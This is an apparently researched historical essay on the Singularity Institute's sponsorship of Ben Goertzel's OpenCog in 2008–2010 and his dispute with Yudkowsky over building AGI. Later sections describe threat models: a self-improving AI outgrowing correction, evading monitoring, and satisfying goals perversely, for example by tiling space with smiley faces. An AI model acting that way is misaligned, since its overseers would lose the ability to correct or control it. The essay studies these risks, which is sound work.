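# The Singularity Institute's dispute over building AGI, 2008–2010

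## The Singularity Institute and Ben Goertzel before 2008

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build a machine with general intelligence. The project's leader, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was also the institute's Director of Research. The institute later dropped the project, and in October 2010 Goertzel published an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea," the claim that progress toward advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. In the dispute, the institute's leading thinkers wanted to understand how to make such a machine safe before anybody built one, while Goertzel wanted to build early, limited versions and learn about safety by studying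 them.

Both positions were several years old by 2008, and the institute had started out nearer to Goertzel's.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine that can reason and learn across the range of tasks humans can do. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, whereas an AGI could learn chess, bookkeeping and chemistry. The term was still new in the 2000s. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the term in a later paper, they cited a 2007 volume that Goertzel had edited with his colleague Cassio Pennachin.

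A machine of that kind might be able to program, and so to work on its own code. If each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. For example, a program might rewrite its planning routines, then use the better planning to choose what to rewrite next. People in these circles used "seed AI" for a program meant to start that process. A hard takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence through this process. For example, a system might match a competent engineer on Monday and outthink every engineer alive by Friday. Nobody knew how fast the process would go, and in his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) reported guesses among believers that ranged from minutes to years.

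Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AGI whose design keeps its goals good for humans even as it improves itself. It would reject a change to its code that sped up its research but removed human welfare from its goals. An existential risk is a threat to the survival of humanity or to its whole future. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, but the 1918 influenza would not, even though it killed tens of millions.

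### An institute founded to build

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, put a very long document online. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) described how to bring about the "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The target date was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. He wanted to move quickly because he thought weapons made with nanotechnology (molecular-scale manufacturing) were the most likely cause of human extinction, and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first to prevent it.

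He did not think one team could write a mind. Volunteers would develop the core of the system in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would then adopt it for a dull and profitable purpose, helping programmers find bugs. Their money and improvements would sustain the work until the program could redesign itself. A nonprofit, the "Singularity Institute", would pay for the first prototype and the final push.

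Yudkowsky founded that nonprofit in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The open-source part of the plan lasted eight months. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked much of the document obsolete and noted that a private research team would now design the seed AI, because he had come to think the job needed fewer resources. Yudkowsky (2001), in the January mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, claimed to have worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

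The institute repeated the aim in April 2001, in a notice that the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. According to the notice, the institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. It was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. The institute was therefore addressing safety within a year of its founding, but nobody there yet saw it as a reason to delay building AI.

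### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays, Yudkowsky recalled that in the 1990s he wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible, by whatever method looked like it might work, and regarded every step in that direction as a pure good. Around 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first as a contingency plan in case his earlier views about ethics were wrong. This study produced his book-length work *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), but he still expected the institute to begin coding as soon as it had the money.

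Yudkowsky broke with his earlier approach to AI in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realized that they would have caused a catastrophe if they had worked. He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to do this.

Yudkowsky reasoned, roughly, that a person who does not know the rules of a domain cannot estimate how much harm that ignorance will do, so an argument for taking the risk can sound excellent and still offer no protection. He compared the situation to ground that may contain a landmine, where the only policy that would have saved him was to refuse to step until he positively knew the ground was safe. To the objection that careless rivals would get there first, which he had once used himself, he replied that the best available project may still not be good enough,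 because the standard for success does not depend on how well other projects do.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections of his change of mind six years later, and the record from the time only partly matches them. According to Timelines, the institute launched a programming language called Flare in July 2001 to help build the AI and cancelled it in 2003, which fits his account. But in April 2003, months after the reversal, Yudkowsky was still telling supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. In 2007 the institute changed its stated purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and fostering a research community around it. The institute had postponed building AGI but had not given it up, which left room for someone like Goertzel.

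### Goertzel's companies and conferences

Goertzel, who had trained as a mathematician, was chief technology officer of Webmind in the late 1990s. The company was trying to create an AGI. It apparently had up to 130 employees before it ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. Goertzel blamed the lack of money rather than the design, which he believed had been close to working, but nobody could check this after the company collapsed.

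He and several collaborators then designed a new system, Novamente. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biographical note from about 2008, lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC, which made AI-controlled characters for online games and virtual worlds, and as head of Biomind, a bioinformatics company. By then he had published eight technical monographs and more than 80 research papers. He was also helping to turn AGI into an academic field, and chaired the programme committee of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008. He was due to chair the next one.

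Goertzel and Yudkowsky were on cordial terms. Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. In March 2002 Yudkowsky asked him to explain how Novamente's goals worked. Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system* that they were too hard to explain in isolation, and instead posted a draft section on Friendly AI from the book he was writing. The exchange took place on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the future of humanity, where the two carried on much of their argument.

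### The disagreement of 2002

When Goertzel wrote *Thoughts on AI Morality* in May 2002, he and Yudkowsky both thought a hard takeoff was plausible. They also agreed that nobody could make an AGI safe by typing in a list of moral rules, because a machine that rewrites itself may delete the rules or reinterpret the words in them. They disagreed about what the machine's top goal should be.

As Goertzel described it, Yudkowsky's proposal made Friendliness (roughly, being good to humans) the supreme goal and every other goal a means to it. For instance, the machine would protect itself only because a working machine can do people more good than a broken one. Humans would teach it what counts as Friendly and keep it away from the outside world until it had learned enough. The machine would then choose changes to itself by how well they served Friendliness, so the goal should last through any number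 of rewrites.

Goertzel thought this very likely to fail. He based this view on his theory of mind, in which concepts form what he called a dual network, with the most abstract concepts at the top controlling the more concrete ones beneath them. Kindness to one particular species is a concrete value. Goertzel argued that if designers put it at the top, the machine's self-revision would soon overturn the whole arrangement.

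He wanted abstract values there instead, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved valuable. A programmer could define these mathematically and wire them in. Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the chemical signals that carry pleasure in the brain. Its satisfaction rose when the system created or preserved such patterns. Life and happiness were harder to wire in because an infant AGI has no concept of either. Human teachers would have to instil those values by rewarding the system when it was around living things and happy people.

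Goertzel admitted that the dual network was a hypothesis and claimed only that his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments. Neither could calculate the odds that a goal would survive repeated self-modification. Yudkowsky apparently guessed that failure was fairly unlikely, while Goertzel guessed that it was extremely likely. In his first reply on SL4, *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) identified the claim about abstraction as the new element in their discussions.

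The conclusion Goertzel drew from this uncertainty mattered more for later events. He wrote that people would understand these questions much better once they had AGIs of moderate, subhuman intelligence to experiment with, and that until then any firm statement about the right route to a moral AGI would be out of place. He had a small example from his own team's work. He reasoned that, in theory, an AGI should need no built-in goal of keeping itself healthy, since it could derive one from its other values. But the team's early prototypes did need one, because the system had to recognize immediately, without reasoning, that using up all its memory was bad. This was a modest lesson from harmless software, but it is the kind of thing people learn by building systems.

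Before the year was over Yudkowsky had looked at the same ignorance and decided that it was a reason to stop.

### Goertzel's plan of 2004

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that he strongly suspected no AGI could keep radically improving itself and still hold to "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for the qualities that people wish they had, such as compassion and a sense of fairness. He proposed his own principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, which calls for maximising happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe.

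A value can survive any number of rewrites and still do nothing for people. Goertzel recognised this, writing that a future run on happiness and growth alone would probably not include the human race. Adding choice was supposed to help, but it is only one of three quantities in the sum, and when two beings want incompatible things, his principle favours the one whose choice adds more happiness and growth. Humans in conflict with a vastly superior intelligence would presumably lose that comparison. Goertzel wrote openly that he did not think humanity's survival was the only thing that counted, though he had a strong personal bias toward it and would never act against his own species.

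Goertzel was also less afraid of accidents than Yudkowsky was. He thought the idea of an AI that grabbed every available resource for itself came from anthropomorphic thinking, and he supposed that somebody would probably have to program in a lust for power to get one. After 2002, Yudkowsky thought of a good outcome as a very small target in a very large space of possible designs, so developers could cause a bad outcome simply by missing the target, even if they programmed in nothing malicious.

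Goertzel advised researching sub-human AI as rapidly and carefully as possible, presenting the findings to the public, and then deciding how to proceed. If self-modifying AGI looked too dangerous, people should build what he called "AI Big Brother", a stable caretaker somewhat smarter than humans that would keep anyone from developing catastrophic technology. If the danger looked acceptable, they should create AGIs as fast as they could. He wanted the research done soon because he feared what people would do with nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2000 for finishing by 2010.

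Near the end of the essay, Goertzel granted that experiments on simple systems would ultimately be of limited value, because the change he was describing would make all earlier expectations obsolete. This large concession fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If results from small systems do not carry over to enormously more intelligent ones, the experiments cannot settle the decision he wanted them for. He kept to the programme anyway, and in 2007 Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* discussed how people should treat early AGIs and teach them ethics.

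### The question in 2008

Yudkowsky's view had not softened by January 2005, when he wrote that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded, and that he would be working for Goertzel if he did not believe this. Timelines dates Goertzel's appointment as the institute's director of research to two years later.

Informed people disagreed about whether an institute with those fears should help to build an AGI. Some of them argued about it in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in the autumn of 2008, when the institute was already paying for work on OpenCog. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful project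 was unlikely to finish first. Another reader answered that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

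## How the institute funded OpenCog and then stopped, 2008–2010

On 28 February 2008 Tyler Emerson, who then led the Singularity Institute, opened its newsletter to supporters, the *February 2008 Update* (2008), by announcing that the institute was sponsoring "a long term initiative" called the Open Cognition Framework, or OpenCog. He wrote that OpenCog would give researchers and programmers a common platform for building and sharing AI programs, so that they could jointly develop "beneficial" AGI.

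Work had started the month before. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the main page of OpenCog's wiki in March 2009, the institute was paying two people by January 2008, Gustavo Gama as a full-time systems engineer and Joel Pitt as a part-time AI software developer. Goertzel's company Novamente supplied the original code. Both organisations were founding sponsors, with the institute contributing mainly money and Novamente mainly staff.

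### What the institute was paying for

OpenCog was a framework, somewhat like an operating system for AI programs. Its central part was the AtomSpace, a store of knowledge in a computer's fast memory that many programs could use at once. The AtomSpace could hold both explicit statements, such as "a cat is an animal", and the weighted connections typical of neural networks. A second part, the CogServer, scheduled and ran the programs that worked on this store.

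Developers could write those programs separately and plug them in. PLN, short for Probabilistic Logic Networks, handled uncertain reasoning. Given that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, for example, it could infer that Tweety probably flies. MOSES searched for a small program to do a given job by generating many candidates, keeping the best and varying those again. Other pieces prepared English sentences for processing or connected the system to a virtual world.

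The framework did not commit users to one theory of intelligence. But the project also included a complete AGI design by Goertzel, then called OpenCog Prime and later CogPrime, and the developers expected the design's roadmap to influence the framework's. The institute was therefore funding both a general tool and, to some extent, the early work on Goertzel's own AGI.

The project's stated long-term goal was the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", and the developers considered safety tools and protocols part of that goal. Goertzel held this position, but in 2002 Yudkowsky had stopped wanting to accelerate AGI development.

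OpenCog's first year went reasonably well for a young open-source project. In June 2008 eleven students began working on it, paid by Google Summer of Code, a programme that funds students to write free software. In October about thirty people came to a developers' workshop at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. The organisers thought the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, had raised attendance, so the institute was bringing in people as well as money. The developers had planned to release the framework in the second half of 2008. Early in 2009 they were running weekly online tutorials and asking for help with a logo.

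### How much it cost

The best indication of how much the institute spent on OpenCog is an early internal draft of its plans, dated 9 January 2008. The institute had $568,842 in hand and proposed to spend about $391,000, including $188,000 on research. The draft lists two core research projects, OpenCog and a set of research fellowships, so if the institute kept to this budget, it spent less than $188,000 on OpenCog that year.

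The real figure was probably much lower. Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000 when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the institute about its finances, and he said it had been roughly constant since 2008. If his salary also came out of the research budget, about $108,000 remained for OpenCog and any other fellows. That amount is a guess, but it would have been enough for one full-time engineer and one part-timer.

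A prospective donor with no ties to the institute later examined its tax filings and published *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). It gives no separate figure for OpenCog, and the donor asked the institute to itemise its programme spending in more detail. It does show that three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, and this money could have funded an expansion in 2008. The institute ran a deficit that year, its only one in the period examined, and the prospective donor thought it was spending the surplus from 2007.

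These were small sums even for the institute. The 2007 Singularity Summit cost $101,577, so a year of OpenCog may have cost about as much as one conference. Still, the money paid for a full-time engineer, and Goertzel later called the institute's support "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground".

### The title of Director of Research

Goertzel's title, Director of Research, suggested a much larger role than he had. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography, describes the Director of Research as "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". In his October 2010 essay, carried on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Goertzel wrote that he took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". He said other people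 directed the rest, which was fine with him. They sometimes discussed running the research in a more unified way but never did. He thought this was perfectly ordinary for a small start-up type of organisation.

His account dates the appointment to 2008, and Timelines to 2007. He may have received the title while the two organisations were still planning the project.

Yudkowsky offered an unflattering explanation of what the institute wanted from the arrangement. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he argued that people who dismiss a strange idea often give a reason other than the one that moved them, so meeting their stated demand changes little. His example was Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who spent six years working out the technical details of his vision and earned a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics who had told Drexler to get a PhD did not change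 their minds.

The original version of the post, from late 2008, also gave examples from the institute. Some people had said they would not support an organisation that developed no code, and the institute took on OpenCog. Others had objected that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, and the institute made "Professor Ben Goertzel" its Director of Research. In both cases, Yudkowsky said, "nothing changes".

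He was illustrating a point about persuasion, so the passage does not establish that credibility was the only motive, and Emerson may well have believed in the project. Still, he was the institute's best-known researcher, and within a year of OpenCog's launch he mentioned it as a failed attempt to satisfy critics and gave no sign that he expected to learn anything about AGI from it.

Yudkowsky seems to have tolerated the project, despite his 2005 warning about Novamente, because he thought Goertzel was unlikely to succeed. In 2010 a reader of LessWrong, the community blog that the institute had founded the year before, quoted the warning and asked how the disagreement had ended. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". Another reader asked whether this meant that Goertzel thought sensibly about the danger or that he was unlikely to succeed.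 Yudkowsky answered that it was "wholly perceived impotence".

If Goertzel was going to fail, sponsoring him added little danger, and the institute could benefit from its association with him. This reasoning depends on a forecast of one man's ability and ignores everyone else. OpenCog was open source, so a more capable team could have taken the code and developed it further. A reader raised a similar concern about other AGI builders, whom Goertzel might help to find funding, partly thanks to his position at the institute. By then Goertzel was helping his friend Hugo de Garis with an AI project at Xiamen University that had a Chinese government grant. The same reader asked how the institute could talk anyone out of building AGI when its own research director was doing so.

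### How the arrangement ended

Goertzel wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. After some delay, Goertzel concluded that it made no sense to remain Director of Research when he was not directing any of the institute's research, and he gave up the title. He stayed on as an adviser, which he said was going great. He also served with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation.

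He gave no dates, but other documents narrow them down. Emerson was still sending out the newsletter in February 2008. Vassar was representing the institute by the October 2009 Summit, where, according to The New Atlantis (2009), he moderated a panel of Yudkowsky, Thiel and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The handover probably happened between those dates. OpenCog's wiki still listed the institute as a major funder in March 2009, but project pages often list sponsors after their funding has ended.

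Goertzel kept the title longer than one would expect given the decline in the relationship. A biography of him from between the 2008 and 2009 AGI conferences includes it, but biographies are poor evidence because organisations copy them from one another and forget to update them. For instance, the Lifeboat Foundation's description of his duties matches the one on the institute's advisors page almost word for word.

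The institute's list of its achievements for 2009 is better evidence. *SIAI—An Examination* reproduces the list, which includes a talk by "SIAI Director of Research Ben Goertzel" at the October Summit, so the institute must have compiled it after that event. A year later Goertzel wrote of the title in the past tense. When LessWrong readers discussed his essay that month, one noticed that he was gone from the institute's team page but was still listed as Director of Research on the advisors page. The reader supposed this was an oversight, and soon added that the institute had fixed it. Goertzel therefore gave up the title between October 2009 and October 2010, a year or more after the busiest period of the sponsorship.

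A later LessWrong comment gave a version of events from the institute's side. The writer, who referred to the institute as "us", objected to a description of Goertzel as a former researcher there. The comment said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary, had long opposed the institute's ideas, and was connected to it only because Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund one of his projects. Another reader pointed out that the title Director of Research could cause a lot of confusion. The reply was that this had been Emerson's mistake.

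The two versions agree on the main facts. In both, Goertzel was never really in charge of the institute's research, and the sponsorship depended on Emerson. But the later comment makes the project sound less important than it was. In January 2008 OpenCog was first among the institute's core research projects, and the institute was paying an engineer to work on it full-time and had told its supporters to expect something long-term.

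### What the institute's researchers did instead

In his October 2010 essay, Goertzel wrote that the institute's research group was not trying to do any practical AGI work. The institute's activities in 2009 support this claim. That year it set up a Visiting Fellows Program, which brought in students from AI-related fields to write papers and give talks, and Yudkowsky finished the long series of essays on rationality that became the core of LessWrong.

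The institute's list of papers and talks for the year has nine entries, and Goertzel's is the only one about how to build an AGI. Carl Shulman wrote on arms control, asking in effect whether rival states could cooperate if they expected machine intelligence to improve itself explosively. He and Henrik Jonsson wrote about machine ethics and superintelligence, and he and Nick Tarleton wrote about which version of consequentialism (the view that an act's results make it right or wrong) a machine might follow. Anna Salamon gave an invited talk at a Santa Fe Institute conference on methods for long-term AI forecasting. She, Steve Rayhawk and three others wrote a paper urging futurists to replace storytelling with probability distributions.

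The most mathematical item was a paper by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, on idealised agents that consider every environment a computer program could generate. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If value has no upper limit, this sum may not converge. Suppose the payoffs are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each term adds 1, so the total grows forever. De Blanc showed that, under fairly general assumptions, an agent with unbounded utility cannot assign any expected utility to its options, so it has no basis for choosing between them. The agent could not run on a real computer, but the result rules out one apparently natural way of specifying a very powerful machine's goals.

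De Blanc's paper fits the first item in the institute's official research programme. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011, copy from April) describes that item as a mathematical theory of general intelligence, specifically ethical general intelligence. The institute acknowledged that nobody had yet connected the existing theory with practical AGI designs. It left most of the design and building of systems to a later "Phase II", so AGI was still part of the plan, after the theory.

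Other parts of the programme did not fit this order. The reader who found the old title on the advisors page also picked out two research areas, "Customization of Existing Open-Source Projects" and "AGI Evaluation Mechanisms". Both seemed to the reader to be AGI work without any theory of Friendliness, and to come from Goertzel's project. So in October 2010 the institute still advertised on its website a kind of research that its own researchers no longer did.

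By early 2011 the institute's spending reflected its new priorities. It told GiveWell that its full-time employees were Vassar, Yudkowsky, Salamon and a chief operating officer, and that the fellows cost about $15,000 a month. It described part of its work as attracting people's interest and laying the groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. The institute had not yet assembled that team, which was meant to build AGI safely, two or three years after it had paid programmers to build a platform for AGI.

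### Why the institute dropped OpenCog

Goertzel attributed the institute's lack of practical AGI work to doctrine. He argued that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not build AGI or publish theories of how to build it, and should instead look for a provably safe design. This explains the direction the institute took, but it doesn't explain the timing well, because Yudkowsky had held the relevant beliefs since 2002 and the institute funded OpenCog anyway.

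The institute also did not treat Goertzel's work as something that might kill everyone. It kept him as an adviser, and in October 2009 he spoke on its main stage about reaching AGI through virtual pets and robot children. According to The New Atlantis, he recalled his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said that he now had seven years left, though the ten years had assumed people would really try. The institute listed this talk among its achievements for the year, which it would be unlikely to have done if it feared his success. Yudkowsky's "mostly harmless" partly explains this, since one can think a goal catastrophic and still enjoy the company of somebody who will not reach it. But it also makes doctrine a weaker explanation for the break. If OpenCog was harmless because it would fail, the institute had no urgent safety reason to stop paying for it, only the ordinary reason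 that the money could do more good elsewhere.

The change of leader fits the timing much better, and both Goertzel and the later commenter from the institute connected the project with Emerson. But the effect of the new leader is hard to separate from that of doctrine. Yudkowsky once said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", a remark that a critic quoted in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. Yudkowsky evidently trusted Vassar with his mission, and Vassar may have dropped OpenCog because he shared Yudkowsky's view of it. Vassar's interests, however, seem to have been broader than Friendly AI. In 2011 the institute told GiveWell that he wanted to organise good thinkers to work on important problems beyond AI. A leader with those interests might have dropped OpenCog simply because it was his predecessor's project.

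There is also plenty of evidence that the institute was loosely run. Its Director of Research did not direct its research, and its website was out of date for months. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that as an intern he had spent over a hundred hours helping to write the organisation's first strategic plan, when it was about eleven years old. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) criticised the institute at length, and Muehlhauser conceded that many of the complaints were correct, "especially re: past organizational competence". An organisation without a strategic plan could take on a project that contradicted its main researcher's beliefs because one leader liked it, and could lose interest under the next. But this does not explain why the institute settled on theory afterwards,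 because a merely disorganised group might just as easily have kept paying two programmers.

Goertzel did not mention money, but it may have mattered too. The institute ran a deficit in 2008, and in 2009 it reported that somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, more than the rough estimate above of what OpenCog cost for a year. The donor who studied the filings found that the institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008 and apparently got more done. Ending the payments to OpenCog's programmers would have been an easy way to save money, particularly if the project had brought none of the credibility that Yudkowsky said people had demanded.

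The sponsorship probably ended when it did because the institute changed leaders. Yudkowsky's doctrine probably mattered more afterwards, when the institute had to choose what to do with its researchers and had nobody like Emerson to argue for building AGI. Goertzel recalled only that OpenCog had fallen outside the institute's focus, and did not mention any debate about whether it was too dangerous to support.

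## What the institute told people who wanted to build AGI

While Goertzel held the title of Director of Research, Yudkowsky was arguing in print that nobody should yet try to build AGI, which Goertzel was already doing. Yudkowsky (2008) made his longest case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006), which predated OpenCog, began by warning that the greatest danger of AI "is that people conclude too early that they understand it".

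Yudkowsky extended the argument in blog posts the following winter, partly in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He held that most possible minds would not share human values, and that a machine with almost the right values could still produce a worthless future. He also argued that a machine that improves itself might soon become too powerful for anyone to correct, so its builders would have to get its goals right before running it.

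### Minds that share no human values

Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with the whole human race inside a tiny circle. Humans find one another easy to predict because evolution gave them all much the same brain, but they mistakenly use that brain to predict minds outside the circle too. His example was an old science-fiction magazine cover showing an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given the monster a human man's taste in women, even though it had evolved separately from humans.

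Goertzel had used a similar point in 2004 to dismiss the fear of a power-hungry AI. Yudkowsky thought it was an equally good reason not to expect a kind one. He thought a machine could kill people without hostility, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

The map alone is weak evidence about how likely a bad outcome is, because programmers do not pick minds at random. They try to make something useful to people, and may produce minds near the human circle far more often than random choice would. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) raised a related doubt about a later version of the argument. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but did not think it followed that they are dangerous. Yudkowsky also expected programmers to aim for a particular kind of mind, and his hope for a good future depended on their aiming well. The disagreement is therefore about how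 accurate they have to be.

### A value system with one part missing

Yudkowsky argued in the January 2009 post *Value is Fragile* that an AI's values have to match human values very accurately. He imagined a mind with nearly everything that humans value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, and so feel the thrill of discovery forever without discovering anything. He claimed that several different omissions would be this harmful, not that every omission would be.

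In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described two ways well-meaning programmers could fail. They could want the wrong thing, which he called philosophical failure, or build something that didn't work as they thought, which he called technical failure. He illustrated the second with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. He warned that the story might be apocryphal, but this kind of error does occur in machine learning.

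His other example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to reward machines for human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from things like facial expressions. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system acts to gain reward, with a specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He wrote that the framework merely separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky himself did. The correction is fair, but much of the worry remains, because any system that learns what happiness is from examples could learn something that matches happiness only in those examples.

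The smiling-faces example also shows why Yudkowsky distrusted experiments on early systems. A weak machine built to produce smiles can do so only by pleasing people, so it looks well-behaved. It would behave differently once it could produce smiles in some other way. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that testing is not enough to guarantee that programmers have passed on their values. Goertzel's plan to learn about safety from subhuman AGIs could work only if such tests gave evidence about stronger systems.

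But a missing value ruins the whole future only if one machine shapes it. If people could still switch off the mind without boredom, or if it had to bargain with others of similar strength, it would be a nuisance that somebody would eventually fix.

### The chance to correct mistakes

Yudkowsky thought people might never get that chance, because of recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965, calling it an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presented the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

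In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how an AI's self-improvement could suddenly accelerate. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each fission set off, on average, about 1.0006 more. Such a reaction dies out if the average is below one and grows until something stops it if the average is above one. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and the process ends. At 1.0006 the total has no limit. Programmers could therefore watch years of modest progress and then lose control after the average rose by about a tenth of one percent.

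The calculations depend on the ratio staying constant. Nobody had measured it for any AI, and it would fall if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against steep diminishing returns, since a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a far more powerful species.

Hanson questioned this step in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. He could imagine machine intelligence speeding up economic growth enormously, but he doubted that one small project could outgrow everybody else, because innovators normally buy, copy and sell improvements, and the gains spread through the economy. If he was right, an AGI with bad goals would be one participant among many. The institute later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.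 Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated again in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, *What I Think, If Not Why*, made his position less dependent on extreme speed than critics often supposed. He said a takeoff of two years would still support his main argument. A two-gigahertz processor carries out about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^17 in two years.

Yudkowsky also described how he expected an AI to go wrong. Researchers with shallow insight would build a machine that improved itself haphazardly, so that its values drifted. Once it became intelligent enough to preserve its goals through later changes, it would keep whatever values it had at that moment forever. He wanted the builders to understand the machine well enough to guarantee its goals through a billion successive modifications. One reader who replied to *What I Think, If Not Why* agreed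 with pretty much everything in it but thought Yudkowsky wasn't being very useful at the moment.

Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that a safety method must not rely on the programmers being able to monitor or rewrite the machine against its will, or to keep control of a reward button. He also thought they could not finish an AGI and add Friendliness afterward. When Shane Legg argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Friendliness needed a concrete AGI design to work on, Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI was already a kind of AGI research, one that ruled out a large share of possible designs as unstable. A team pursuing one of those designs might get an AGI sooner, but in his view it would then have to start again with a different design.

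### The proposal to rebuild EURISKO

Yudkowsky had some experience discouraging people from building AGI. He once partly convinced a man who had hoped to evolve an AI by finding the right measure of fitness. The man then exclaimed that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought that saying the same about his own early proposals would have been too proud, because they were never close to working.

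In June 2009 a programmer in Russia, posting on LessWrong as cousin_it, made a more modest suggestion in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* EURISKO was a program from the early 1980s that looked for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Its author, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written AM, a program that explored mathematics. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that AM apparently failed because it could not discover powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it uncovered, so he had EURISKO explore the rules as well. With EURISKO's help he won a tournament of the space-combat game Traveller two years in a row, as *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* recounts.

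Lenat never released the code, and as far as cousin_it knew, nobody had reproduced the results. Cousin_it found this laughable and suggested that the program might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. He wanted the site's programmers to write an open-source version to find out.

Yudkowsky answered that this approach led only to AGI, not to Friendly AI. He was glad the code was unpublished and did not think rebuilding it would help humanity. Asked whether he really believed an impressive program was so close to a disaster, he said it depended on the program. He saw a noticeable chance that anything even slightly more impressive than earlier attempts would go badly wrong, because he did not know how many harmless steps came before the fatal one.

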